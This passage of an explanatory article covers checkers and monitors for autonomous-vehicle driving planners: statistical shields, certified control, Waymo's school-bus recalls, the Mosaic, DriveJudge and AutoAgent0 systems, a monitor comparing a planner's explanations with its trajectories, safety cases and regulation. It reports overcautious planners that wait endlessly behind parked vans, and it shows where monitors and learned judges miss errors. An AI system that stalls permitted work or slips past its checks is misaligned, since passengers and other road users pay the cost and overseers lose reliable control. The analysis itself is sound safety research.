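For example, if 20 out of 1,000 observed drivers failed to give way, the best estimate is 2 per cent, but the true rate could easily be 3 per cent, so the shield would use a rate of about 3 per cent. With 100,000 observations, it could use a rate much closer to 2 per cent and restrict the planner less. The guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty, and only if drivers keep behaving as they did when the developers collected the data.

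### Certified control

Another remedy is certified control. The planner must supply evidence with each proposal, and a simple checker tests the proposal against the sensor data.

Suppose the planner proposes to continue along a street at 10 m/s. It might have to submit lidar readings showing that the road is clear for at least its stopping distance. If its neural network has failed to detect a parked trailer within that distance, it will have no such readings to submit, because the laser beams have bounced off the trailer. The checker then rejects the proposal. It doesn't need its own obstacle detector because, as with the sorted list, checking an answer is easier than finding it.

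Bansal and colleagues compare certified control with their own design, in which the safety layer looks for obstacles in parallel with the planner. Certified control intervenes only if a mistake affects what the car is about to do, so it doesn't react to an overlooked obstacle that is not in the way. But it can't begin checking until the planner has finished, whereas a parallel safety layer can warn the planner earlier. The car may also brake needlessly if the trajectory is safe but the planner fails to assemble the evidence that it is safe. Bansal and colleagues regard this as a loss of performance rather than safety, although needless braking might lead to a rear-end collision.

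Sensor evidence is most useful for checking the assumption that the car has detected everything. It can show that a lane is empty now, but not that the lane will stay empty or that the car is allowed to use it.

### School buses and missing rules

A checker can also fail because it lacks a rule it needs, even when all its measurements are right. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers Waymo cars that might slow down but not stop on faster roads after detecting a flooded lane. In another recall that year, NHTSA warned that Waymo's software might let a car enter a closed motorway construction zone and continue at speed. A checker that tested only for collisions with other road users could accept both behaviours.

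School buses are the best-documented case. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and remain stopped. NHTSA began investigating Waymo in October 2025, and its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) refers to a media report of a car that did not stop and remain stopped for a bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The following month, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), a message from NHTSA to Waymo, mentioned a letter from the Austin school district citing 19 incidents.

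Waymo explained one cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had a feature for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. When a car was stopping or had stopped for a school bus, the software could classify the car as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car could drive on while the school bus's stop signals were still active.

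The feature predated the problem, which started with a software release dated 20 August 2025 that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. The new predictions sometimes indicated that the car was in the way when it should have stayed put. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions related to this behaviour. By 17 November it had updated all 3,067 affected cars so that they no longer prioritised moving out of the way over remaining stopped.

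This was a misaligned ranking, and an unusual one, because it came from behaviour that was meant to be considerate. The case also shows how a change to one component can expose a fault in another that had caused no known trouble. The recall report does not mention a separate checker, so it doesn't establish whether one accepted these trajectories. But a checker with no rule about school buses will accept any apparently collision-free trajectory past one. For this kind of mistake m is close to 100 per cent, and only the planner's objective keeps the car stationary.

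Waymo pointed out that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. That reduces the risk, but a child may step out from in front of the bus, which blocks the sensors' view. Requiring everyone to stop protects children even when assumptions about visibility and movement fail.

A rule can also fail when the car applies it using wrong information. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) on one such case. On 12 January 2026, after the recall, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The car evidently had some rule about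 school buses, since it stopped, but one wrong answer was enough to make it proceed.

The board has not yet determined the probable cause. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a further inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026 because most of the incidents happened after the company said the software fix was complete. The agency is examining whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

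## Judging driving quality as well as safety

A checker that tests only for safety accepts both a smooth pass and an endless wait. Developers could also have the checker rank the trajectories left after it rejects the dangerous ones, and choose the one that people would like best.

### From rejecting to choosing

A component that chooses between trajectories has to rank them, and that ranking is an objective that may be misaligned, just as the planner's may. If engineers write the ranking as a formula, they can read it, but they can also repeat mistakes that developers make when designing rewards, such as leaving out comfort.

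The safety guarantee still holds as long as the checker tests every trajectory the chooser can pick, because a planner with a chooser attached is still a planner. But the guarantee is not evidence that the chooser ranks trajectories well.

A chooser also needs several trajectories to choose from. It can pick the smooth pass around the double-parked van only if a planner has proposed it. If an overly cautious planner submits one trajectory per cycle, and that trajectory is always to wait behind the van, the chooser has no alternative. Designers can provide alternatives by asking one planner for several trajectories or by running different planners side by side.

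### How Mosaic scores trajectories

Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, ran two planners side by side. PDM-Closed follows hand-written rules and considers 15 combinations of speed and position in the lane. FlowDrive is a neural network, used here with some extra processing of its output. Each cycle has four steps:

1. Each planner proposes a trajectory.
2. The checker assumes that all other road users keep their speed and direction. It rejects a trajectory if the car would cause a collision within two seconds.
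3. The chooser scores whatever passed, and the car drives the trajectory with the highest score.
4. If neither trajectory passed, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s².

This checker can't support a proof like Pek and Althoff's, because it relies on one prediction per road user and nothing tests the emergency stop. Le Large and colleagues kept it simple on purpose, and a stricter checker could replace it without changes to the chooser.

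The score is

collision × road × direction × movement × (7T + 5P + 2C) / 14.

Each term lies between 0 and 1:

- The collision term falls with the share of the car's area that would overlap another object.
- The road term is the share of the trajectory that stays on the drivable area.
- The direction term falls to 0.5 and then 0 as the car drives further against the traffic.
- The movement term is 1 if the car covers at least a fifth of the distance expected at its current speed, and shrinks to 0 as the distance does.
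- T is the time to a predicted collision, counted up to three seconds.
- P is for progress along the route.
- C is for comfort, meaning limits on acceleration and jerk.

The movement term makes this formula penalise waiting much more heavily than PDMS, which gives a safe and comfortable standstill a score of 7/12. If the car is expected to cover 40 metres, a trajectory that covers 4 metres loses half its score, and one that covers none scores zero. The chooser therefore picks a standstill only when no candidate scores above zero.

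The collision term penalises slight collisions only lightly. If 5 per cent of a trajectory's area overlaps another car, the trajectory loses only 5 per cent on this term, although T will usually fall as well. The formula works best after a checker has removed such trajectories.

The weights encode a preference between making progress and keeping a safe time to collision. Suppose one trajectory makes full progress (P = 1) but has a predicted collision time of 1.5 seconds, which gives T = 0.5. Another drops back, which gives P = 0.7 and T = 1. Both are comfortable. The first scores 0.75 and the second 0.89, so the planner chooses the second. If the weight on progress were doubled and the weight on T halved, the first would score 0.89 and the second 0.81, and the planner would choose the first.

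### Mosaic's results

Le Large and colleagues tested the system on 1,118 closed-loop scenarios from nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded traffic. nuPlan scores each scenario from 0 to 100. A serious violation reduces the score to zero. Otherwise, the score is an average of measures such as progress, comfort and time to collision.

| Configuration | At-fault collisions | Scenarios scoring zero | nuPlan score |
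|---|---|---|---|
| Both planners, no checker | 40 | 38 | 92.82 |
| PDM-Closed with checker | 17 | 28 | 92.37 |
| FlowDrive with checker | 15 | 23 | 93.37 |
| Both planners with checker | 16 | 17 | 94.18 |

Removing the checker raised the number of collisions from 16 to 40, even though the chooser's formula penalises collisions. The chooser can only pick the better of two proposed trajectories, and sometimes both were dangerous. In one scenario, a vehicle turned left across the car's path. The checker rejected both trajectories and the car braked, but without the checker the car followed one of them and crashed.

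Le Large and colleagues examined the 16 remaining collisions. Ten were faults of the benchmark that no planner could have avoided. Five of these scenarios started with the car already in a collision or about to be in one, and the other five had false or unstable detections in the recording. Four more collisions came from noisy detections and the assumption that all road users keep a constant speed and direction. In the last two, the other vehicle caused the crash, but the benchmark assigned fault to the wrong one. Since the ten unavoidable collisions would occur in any configuration, the checker reduced the number of avoidable collisions from about 30 to 6.

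With the checker on, choosing between planners made no real difference to collisions (15, 17 and 16), but it raised the driving score by 0.8 points over the better planner, and fewer scenarios scored zero. In 4 of the 14 scenario types, however, the combination scored up to 2.4 points lower than the better planner alone. One planner was consistently stronger in those scenarios, and the chooser sometimes switched to the weaker one.

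Halving or doubling the weights on progress and time to collision changed the overall score by at most 0.33 points. This suggests that the score isn't sensitive to the exact weights, but it doesn't show that the weights are right. The two proposals tied in 52.6 per cent of time steps, so no choice of weights could matter in those steps.

On interPlan, a harder benchmark, the combination scored 54.10, compared with 44.05 and 42.68 for the planners alone. In ten scenarios with crashed cars in the road, each planner scored zero alone, but switching between them raised the score to 29.80. In the ten scenarios most like the double-parked van, where the car has to overtake a parked vehicle, the combination scored 26.85 and FlowDrive alone scored 26.63. The chooser hardly helped there, presumably because neither planner often proposed a good way past.

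Le Large and colleagues also based their formula on the benchmark's scoring formula, so the chooser selected plans using criteria similar to those it was later graded on. In a version of the nuPlan test where other vehicles repeat their recorded movements, Mosaic scored 95.56 and the original human drivers scored 93.53, but passengers might still prefer the human drivers.

### A benchmark that marks people down

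EPDMS, the extended version of PDMS, is now a common score for comparing planners. It multiplies four terms, for avoiding at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area, driving in the right direction and obeying traffic lights. It then multiplies the result by a weighted average of time to collision, progress, lane keeping and two measures of comfort.

Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DriveCritic*, scored the trained drivers in the benchmark's recordings. The drivers averaged 0.90 out of 1 on the test scenes. Their collision record was perfect, but they scored only 0.87 for both progress and lane keeping.

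The definitions of those two terms explain why. A car fails lane keeping if it stays more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for more than two seconds, whatever the reason. The progress term compares the distance the car covered with the distance PDM-Closed would have covered, so a driver who holds back out of courtesy can lose points.

Suppose time to collision and progress each have a weight of 5, while lane keeping and the two comfort measures each have a weight of 2. A driver moves over slightly to get round a stopped van, failing lane keeping but scoring 0.95 for progress. If everything else is perfect, the total is 13.75/16, or 0.86. A trajectory that stays in the middle of the lane and scores 0.7 for progress, with everything else perfect, gets 14.5/16, or 0.91. With these weights, moving over scores higher only if it gains more than 0.4 in progress.

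To expose this problem, Song and colleagues collected pairs of trajectories, each made up of the human driver's trajectory and an alternative from a fixed list. In 663 test pairs, one trajectory kept to its lane and the other made clearly more progress. The person who labelled these pairs chose the human trajectory in 608. In another 503 pairs, the human had made unusually little progress and the alternative was faster but otherwise just as good by the benchmark's rules. The labeller chose the human trajectory in 304 of these.

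EPDMS agreed with the labels in 41.4 per cent of all these pairs, which is worse than chance. Song and colleagues selected scenes where they expected the score to fail, so that figure does not describe ordinary driving. The paper's main author labelled the whole test set alone, so the labels reflect one expert's judgement.

Song and colleagues then trained a vision-language model to choose between the trajectories from camera images, a map and the scores for progress and lane keeping. Its choices matched the labels in 76.0 per cent of pairs. A rule that always picked the human trajectory would have matched them in 78 per cent, although the model was not told which trajectory was the human one. The model also changed its choice in about 18 per cent of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the two trajectories.

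### Deciding which rules apply

*DriveJudge* keeps the benchmark's rules but uses a vision-language model to mark each of seven rules as useful or questionable in a given scene. Ordinary software then calculates the scores for the useful rules and combines them. When a car is passing a stopped truck, for example, the model might mark lane keeping as questionable and the collision rules as useful.

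The researchers collected short clips of human driving that had scored badly on at least some rules, and asked human annotators whether the driving was reasonable in the circumstances. The annotators accepted a driver crossing a double yellow line to get round a stopped truck but not a driver staying in the opposite lane too long, although a fixed rule about lanes penalises both.

The test set had 1,083 clips, of which 23.3 per cent were unreasonable. The main measure was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen reasonable clip scores higher than a randomly chosen unreasonable one. Random scoring would give 50 per cent. EPDMS reached 57.7 per cent and *DriveJudge* 78.9 per cent. A similar model trained to score each clip directly, without the rules, reached 68.7 per cent, so exact calculations of distances and lanes seem to help, perhaps because such models are poor at judging them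 from pictures.

These clips were also deliberately difficult. Every driver in them had already lost points under the rules, so EPDMS was of limited use for distinguishing good driving from bad.

The same paper reused the *DriveCritic* pairs after removing those with no clear winner, which left 862 of the 1,166. EPDMS agreed with 56.5 per cent of the remaining labels, up from 41.4 per cent for the full set. It agreed with about 485 labels in both cases, so nearly all the removed pairs had been counted as disagreements. The mismatch between EPDMS and people is real, but the 41.4 per cent figure made it look larger than it is.

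The mismatch may matter less for comparing planners' average performance. *DriveJudge* gave all eight tested planner versions higher scores than EPDMS did, but ranked them almost identically. Only two adjacent versions swapped places, and their *DriveJudge* scores differed by 0.001. A score that ranks planners sensibly over thousands of ordinary scenes can still be a poor guide to what a car should do behind a particular van, which is what a chooser has to decide.

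### A pass mark for quality

*AutoAgent0* sets a minimum quality as well as ranking. It rejects any trajectory that scores below 0.43 on a formula adapted from PDMS:

N × D × V × (5T + 5P + 2L) / 12.

N is 0 if the software predicts a collision within a short period. D depends on whether the trajectory ends on the road. T is 0 if the car would come too close to a collision, and V is 0 if it would come too close to hitting a pedestrian. P measures progress, and L measures lane keeping.

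A trajectory that stands still but is otherwise perfect scores 7/12, or 0.58, and passes. A trajectory that makes full progress but comes too close to another vehicle can get the same score and also pass, because safety and progress are added together and one can compensate for the other. The designers prevented this for pedestrians by introducing V, which reduces the whole score to zero.

They also tried other pass marks on 34 simulated routes:

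| Pass mark | Collisions | Routes that timed out | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 | 4 | 70.6% |
| 0.40 | 4 | 2 | 85.3% |
| 0.43 | 2 | 2 | 88.2% |
| 0.45 | 5 | 2 | 82.4% |
| 0.60 | 1 | 8 | 76.5% |
| 0.84 | 0 | 12 | 64.7% |

The middle rows differ by only a few collisions, which could be chance. The trend is clearer at the bottom, where four times as many cars ran out of time at 0.60 as at 0.43, even though a trajectory that makes no progress can no longer pass at 0.60. The stricter mark also rejects every trajectory that comes too close to another vehicle, which probably explains some of the delay. When the checker rejects a trajectory that waits, the planner may still have no better one to offer, and a car with no acceptable trajectory brakes.

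*AutoAgent0* handles long waits with a separate rule that starts the software's recovery routine once the car has been blocked for some time, even though waiting is safe. At a simulated construction site, the planner alone got stuck just under halfway along its route, while the full system found a way round and finished. A passenger behind the double-parked van would want this behaviour, which requires the system to keep track of the wait and be able to propose something new.

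The recovery routine raised route completion from 74.0 to 83.4 per cent, but it also raised collisions per route from 0.050 to 0.145. The planner alone had 0.445. The simulator also paused while the vision-language model chose a manoeuvre, which typically took more than four seconds, long enough for a car at 10 m/s to travel over 40 metres.

On a second benchmark, the share of driving within comfort limits also fell, from 93.4 to 76.0 per cent for one planner and by about 20 percentage points or more for two others. The researchers had replaced the comfort term in PDMS with lane keeping, because the controller determines the car's actual acceleration. They attribute the loss to recovery manoeuvres that prioritise progress over smoothness. Whatever the cause, the outside component had no comfort term, so it could not choose a manoeuvre for being smoother.

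### Comparing a planner's reasoning with its trajectory

Some recent planners write a short explanation before they output a trajectory, such as "change lane left because the traffic ahead is slow". An external checker can then also test whether the trajectory does what the explanation describes.

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) tested the idea on 150 outputs of Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model from Nvidia. They first judged whether each output's explanation was reliable, meaning it fitted the scene, described a safe manoeuvre and made sense. A third were unreliable, usually because they mentioned something that was not there or that the camera images did not support. Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 did not match the trajectory that came with them.

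The explanations were least reliable for lane changes and yielding, where people's preferences matter most. Only 16 of 42 explanations for lane changes and 3 of 8 for yielding were reliable, compared with 40 of 52 for following another vehicle.

A trajectory's coordinates can appear to contradict an explanation that is accurate. In one case, the model planned to move left around a rubbish bin, but the trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right of where the car had been heading, because the road curved right. Relative to its lane, the car had moved left as the explanation stated, from 0.96 metres right of centre to 0.54 metres left of it. Yu and colleagues therefore gave lane-relative positions to their monitor, which improved its accuracy with all four AI models they used as judges.

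Nine of the 100 trajectories were unsafe, and seven of those contradicted their explanations. The monitor flagged all seven. It also flagged between 18 and 38 of the 91 safe trajectories, depending on the judge. The fastest judge took about a tenth of a second, roughly the time the planner takes to produce a new trajectory, but gave the most false alarms. Requiring two alarms in a row made one judge's alarms much more reliable, but increased the share of contradictions it missed from 12 to 40 per cent.

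These numbers are small, and one person labelled most of the examples. The monitor also had an advantage because people had already removed the unreliable explanations, which nobody could do for a moving car. Yu and colleagues did not test what would happen if alarms changed the driving.

Even a perfect monitor of this kind would miss the other two unsafe trajectories, because they matched their explanations. It would also miss overcautious driving that the planner explains accurately, such as staying behind the van because the van is stopped. The monitor checks only whether the planner's reasoning and trajectory agree, so it can't detect a preference that passengers don't share.

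### What a context-aware judge costs in proof

A learned judge that takes the scene into account matches human judgments more often than fixed rules do. But as with other learned checkers, engineers can only estimate how often it is right.

The formula in *DriveJudge* shows why the judge's position in the system matters. It lets the model switch off any rule, including the one against collisions, in which case the collision term becomes 1 even for a trajectory that hits someone. The model's instructions describe the collision rule as always critical, but the formula does not enforce this. The larger version of the model improved during training but still made the wrong choice on at least one of the seven rules in about one validation clip in ten.

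Most such mistakes would probably concern softer rules, but mistakes that only distort a score in a benchmark could be dangerous in a car. If a judge made ten decisions a second and wrongly switched off the collision rule in one of every thousand, it would do so about every 100 seconds. The researchers tested *DriveJudge* only on recorded driving and did not propose it as a checker.

Designers can limit the harm from the judge's mistakes by fixing some rules and letting the judge relax others. A checker with fixed limits could first reject every trajectory that comes too close to where other road users might be. The judge could then decide whether the car may cross a solid line to pass the van. If it wrongly allowed this, the car would cross the line illegally, but only on a trajectory that had passed the collision test. The developer could still prove the claim about collisions, under the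 usual assumptions, but would need statistical evidence for any claim about solid lines.

The difficult part is deciding which rules a judge may relax. A developer who lets a judge relax the rule about solid lines would still have good reason to keep the rule about stopping for school buses fixed, because a collision test cannot replace that rule. Keeping it fixed will occasionally make a car wait when a sensible driver would go.

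## What a safety case can claim from a checker

A safety case begins with a broad claim, for example that a robotaxi is acceptably safe to carry passengers in a certain city. The developer breaks this claim into narrower ones until there is evidence for each. Because engineers can verify a checker much more thoroughly than a learned planner, a developer may want to base the whole case on the checker.

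### A safety case that relies only on the checker

The developer would have to support about five claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What the claim leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The car drives only trajectories that have passed the test, including its fallbacks | Design review, and trials in which engineers make the planner fail on purpose | Whether the test is a good one |
| If the assumptions hold, a trajectory that passes will not make the car cause a collision | Mathematical proof | Collisions that other people cause |
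| The checker's software and hardware run the test correctly and in time | Code verification, fault analysis and timing measurements | Situations for which the test has no rule |
| The assumptions hold often enough where the car will drive | Sensor trials, recorded traffic, simulation and road driving | Other cities, other weather and other planners |
| The fallback leaves the car somewhere safe | Analysis of stopping places, and records of past interventions | What the stopped car does to the traffic around it |

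Together, these claims support the conclusion that the car will rarely cause a collision. The design review, the proof and the code verification remain valid when the developer installs a new planner, but the evidence about the assumptions may not. The crash rate also depends on how often the planner makes unsafe proposals and which kinds of unsafe proposals the checker misses.

That evidence is also hard to collect on the road. Suppose the developer wants to show that the checker misses less than 1 per cent of unsafe proposals. If the checker catches 300 in a row, the developer can be about 95 per cent confident, because a checker that missed 1 per cent would catch 300 in a row only about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But a planner that makes one unsafe proposal per 5,000 miles needs 1.5 million miles to produce 300. Testing the checker separately therefore saves no driving, because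 driving those miles without a crash would show directly, with the same confidence, that the car crashes less than once per 500,000 miles.

Testing the checker reduces the test driving needed only if engineers can produce unsafe proposals on purpose, either in simulation or with a malicious planner like Pek and Althoff's. The result then applies only to the kinds of mistake the engineers produced, and the real planner may make others.

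Even with perfect evidence, the conclusion leaves out passengers hurt by emergency braking, pedestrians hit through nobody's fault, and endless waits behind double-parked vans.

### Waymo's validation layer and Critic

Waymo uses a checker but bases its decisions on much more than the checker. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, a blog post from August 2026, describes a separate validation layer in the car that tests every trajectory the planner proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. The layer acts as a "hard backstop" if a trajectory would break a limit or risk a collision. The layer is itself based on AI, and Waymo would need statistical evidence for its learned parts instead of the proof in the table.

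Another post, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, describes a single large model that underlies Waymo's planner and evaluation tools. The model's outputs include both the car's trajectories and "signals for trajectory validation". If the validation layer relies on those signals, one error in the model could cause the planner and the checker to fail together. The layer may well have other sources of information. But neither post reports how often it rejects a trajectory, how many unsafe ones it misses, or how often its mistakes coincide with the planner's, so outsiders can't judge how independent it is.

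Waymo judges comfort separately, with a system called the Critic. It analyses simulated driving and millions of miles of road driving a week, checking for unsafe and illegal driving as well as rough turns and uncomfortable braking. Because it can examine a whole drive, it could in principle detect a ten-minute wait behind a van that a trajectory checker would miss. This would not shorten that wait, but engineers could use the recording to improve the planner.

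Waymo argues that without a good Critic, the planner risks "grading its own homework". However, Waymo also uses the Critic to train the planner and then to verify that fixes have worked. The planner may have learned the Critic's mistakes, so high scores from the Critic are weaker evidence than they seem. Waymo also collects feedback from riders and communities, which is a useful check on the Critic because it comes from some of the people the driving affects.

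Waymo applies twelve acceptance criteria before a major software update or a launch in a new city. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* states that no single metric or method is enough to evaluate an automated car, so the company combines several kinds of evidence. A steering committee and a safety board then help ensure that the remaining risk stays within targets set in advance. After deployment, Waymo compares its predictions with what happens on the road.

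Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* sorts hazards into architectural, behavioural and in-service operational ones. Roughly, a failed braking computer is an architectural hazard, driving past a stopped school bus is a behavioural one, and a fleet stranded by a power cut is an operational one. A checker mainly helps with behavioural hazards, and only those its rules cover. According to the same post, a safety case must also justify its acceptance criteria and show that its evaluation methods are credible. A developer who relied only on a checker would struggle to do this, because they would have to explain why collisions caused by the car are the only outcome worth measuring.

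The strongest public evidence is about Waymo's whole service. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a British consultation paper, cites peer-reviewed research by Waymo covering 56.7 million driverless miles, which found 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries. It also cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury than the general driving population. These results are good evidence that the cars are safe where they drive, but they don't show how much of the improvement, if any, comes from the validation layer. They also don't measure how long the cars kept anyone waiting.

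Waymo also has a commercial interest in how regulators view checkers. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems, in which one network turns sensor data into steering commands, had not met the company's safety bar at its scale (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*). Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are building systems closer to that design. The article notes that the safety standards Waymo wants regulators to adopt favour a company with a long driving record, and that Waymo's experience makes its argument more credible but does not settle the debate.

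### NVIDIA's two stacks and a supervising driver

The chipmaker NVIDIA supplies driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA. An end-to-end AI model does the main driving, while separate conventional software, which NVIDIA calls the classical safety stack, runs in parallel to provide redundancy and guardrails. As described, the design resembles a doer paired with a checker. But in its announcement, NVIDIA does not explain which stack takes priority when they disagree, or give test results for the combination.

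The announcement says the CLA earned five stars from Euro NCAP, the European safety rating programme, partly because of its collision-avoidance features. The rating is independent evidence about the car, but it does not show how often the safety stack would catch a bad trajectory from the AI model.

The CLA's system is also only level 2, so a human driver has to supervise it. If the car hesitates behind a double-parked van, the driver can take over and steer round it within seconds, and if the car follows too closely for comfort, the driver can correct it. A misaligned objective therefore matters less while the driver is paying attention, so the safety case has to include evidence that drivers do pay attention and can take over in time.

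This argument would not hold for a car without a supervising driver. NVIDIA presents the same software as a path to level 4, where the car drives itself within set conditions. A developer who used it for level 4 would have to replace every part of the safety case that depended on the driver, including any assumption that someone will deal with a car that won't move.

### Engineering standards

Two international standards divide safety risks by their cause. ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers harm from malfunctions, such as a failed computer or a programming error. ISO 21448 (2022) covers harm that occurs even when everything works as designed, for example because a detector cannot recognise an overturned trailer. A checker needs evidence covering both kinds of risk, because verified code on reliable hardware can still run a test that is unsuitable for the road.

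Both standards aim to avoid unreasonable risk, a principle that *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes as central to them. *Risk Management Core* (2023) explains that some risk remains even if a car behaves exactly as its designers specified. Developers therefore need criteria for how much risk is acceptable. A proof about the checker can't supply these criteria, because people must decide what level of risk to accept.

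UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, lists what a safety case for an autonomous product should address, but sets no pass marks for driving. IEEE 2846 is narrower, covering the assumptions that a safety model makes about other road users.

The two ISO standards define harm as injury or damage to people's health. Braking sharply enough to cause a rear-end collision therefore counts as a hazard, but a ten-minute wait normally does not. A developer can meet both standards with a car that passengers and other drivers find exasperating.

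### What the law requires

Some laws go beyond injury. The table shows three sets of rules as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rules | Status | Requirements on traffic flow, comfort or manners |
|---|---|---|
| European Union regulation on fully automated vehicles | In force since 2022, amended in March 2026 | Avoid disrupting traffic; anticipate others and change speed gently |
| United Nations Regulation No. 185 | Not yet in force | Avoid unreasonable disruption to traffic |
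| British safety principles | Draft; consultation closed in September | Drive smoothly and predictably; be considerate to vulnerable road users |

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets some numerical limits that a checker could enforce. If a vehicle carries standing or unbelted passengers, its combined horizontal acceleration should normally stay below 2.4 m/s², and its jerk below 5 m/s³. A shuttle bus that brakes at 2 m/s² in a bend can then have a lateral acceleration of no more than about 1.3 m/s², since √(2.4² − 2²) ≈ 1.3. This limit is meant to stop people from falling over, though it also makes the ride more comfortable.

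The regulation also covers one kind of fallback, for when the car has to give up driving, such as after a component failure. The car should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s² and stop in the safest possible place, given the traffic. Emergency braking to avoid a collision may exceed this limit. The car may set off again only after its own checks, or an operator, confirm that the cause is gone.

The requirement to avoid disrupting traffic sets no numerical limit. An approval authority can therefore object to a car that keeps blocking lanes, but there is no definite point at which the car fails. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds a similar duty for cars that park themselves, which must avoid any negative effect on traffic flow in the car park. It also makes it possible to approve such cars in unlimited numbers, while other uses of fully automated vehicles remain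 limited to 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type.

*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) found that the European regulation and an older United Nations regulation on lane keeping both treat safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, without explicitly allowing for broader kinds of harm. The European regulation measures this risk against manually driven vehicles in comparable services. A safety case that relied only on a checker would also fail to meet this standard, because it would contain no comparison with human drivers.

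The United Nations rules of June 2026 exist in two versions, for countries with different approval systems. Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries on 30 July that the regulation will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so it can't take effect before late January 2027. Each country has to adopt the other version, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, separately.

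Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global regulation, quotes a requirement that the car's driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision". A checker can support a claim close to this. But the car must also try to reduce the severity of a collision it cannot avoid, whoever caused it, and the manufacturer must show in a safety case that the whole system is free from unreasonable risk. The draft sets no numerical performance limits and requires no particular technology, so a manufacturer does not have to use a separate checker.

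The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) lists avoiding unreasonable disruption to traffic and reacting properly to priority vehicles among the behaviours that the draft covers. Regulators are still working out what counts as unreasonable. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a British proposal to make clear that a car may use a slip road, slow down for traffic lights or wait to turn across traffic, even though others have to adapt their speed. This is sensible, since all drivers sometimes delay others. The proposal doesn't settle whether it is unreasonable for a car to wait behind a van for ten minutes when most drivers would have gone round it within one.

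A requirement also needs a method of assessment. In a September 2026 paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, Britain pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no specific provisions for assessing them. If the rule on disruption is one of these, an approval authority will have to use its own judgement. Countries may adopt the accompanying guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

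In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the global regulation does not change American law unless the government adopts it. The federal road safety agency is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, which may include a chapter on safety cases. Consumer Reports wants independent experts or the agency itself to evaluate safety cases, because otherwise they could become "unreviewed self-attestations". Independent review matters for a case based on a checker because a reader impressed by the proof may pay too little attention to the assumptions.

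### Britain's careful and competent driver

British law compares automated cars with careful and competent human drivers, a standard that the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes as the legal benchmark for people. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write principles for deciding whether a car can drive itself safely and legally. The ten draft principles include controlling the car smoothly, behaving in ways that other road users understand, and being considerate around pedestrians, cyclists and others at particular risk.

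The government considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because early British deployments will be too small to show whether a car has met it. The draft relies on observable behaviour instead. The agencies responsible for driving tests and vehicle approval have adapted the framework driving examiners use for people, initially for pilot services. The Dutch vehicle authority is similarly considering comparing automated lane keeping with a driver good enough to begin training as an examiner.

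An examiner can judge things that a trajectory checker cannot, such as undue hesitation, which the British driving test penalises. An examiner in a car waiting behind the double-parked van would notice the hesitation within a minute or two. But none of the ten draft principles explicitly requires a car to make progress, so a hesitant car might still pass. An examiner also sees only a small sample of driving, which is enough to reveal a habit but not a rare and dangerous mistake.

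The law firm CMS's briefing *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives 9 September 2026 as the closing date for comments. Beyond the Vote (2026), a website that summarises parliamentary papers, reports that the full regulatory framework should follow by late 2027.

### Do driving manners need certifying?

Engineers who separate the checker from the planner often want to certify only the checker. Koopman and Wagner treated failures of the learned part as drivability problems. Pek, Koschi and Althoff expected that manufacturers would have to certify only the safety layer. There is a reasonable case that the market will correct the problems this leaves uncertified, though neither paper argues this.

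Passengers who have an unpleasant ride can complain or use another company, and a car that is stuck behind parked vans for much of the day earns little money. Commercial pressure has worked at least once, since Waymo made its cars more assertive partly so it could expand in San Francisco. Companies can also change a planner far more quickly than governments can change a rule, and the global regulation took about ten years to draft. People disagree about good driving, so an official standard for driving manners would impose one group's preferences on everyone.

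Stricter rules could also lead to more deaths if they delayed cars that are safer than human drivers. Some respondents to the Department for Transport raised this concern about setting the standard above "careful and competent".

The market is a poor check on inconsiderate driving because most of the people affected are not the company's customers. Suppose a robotaxi with one passenger blocks a street for ten minutes, with 20 people in the vehicles behind it. The passenger loses 10 of the 210 minutes lost in total, or less than 5 per cent. If the robotaxi is empty, no customer on board loses any time. Passengers may also like driving that others dislike, such as a cut-in that saves them half a minute and makes the driver behind brake. The company then has a commercial reason to keep the planner as it is.

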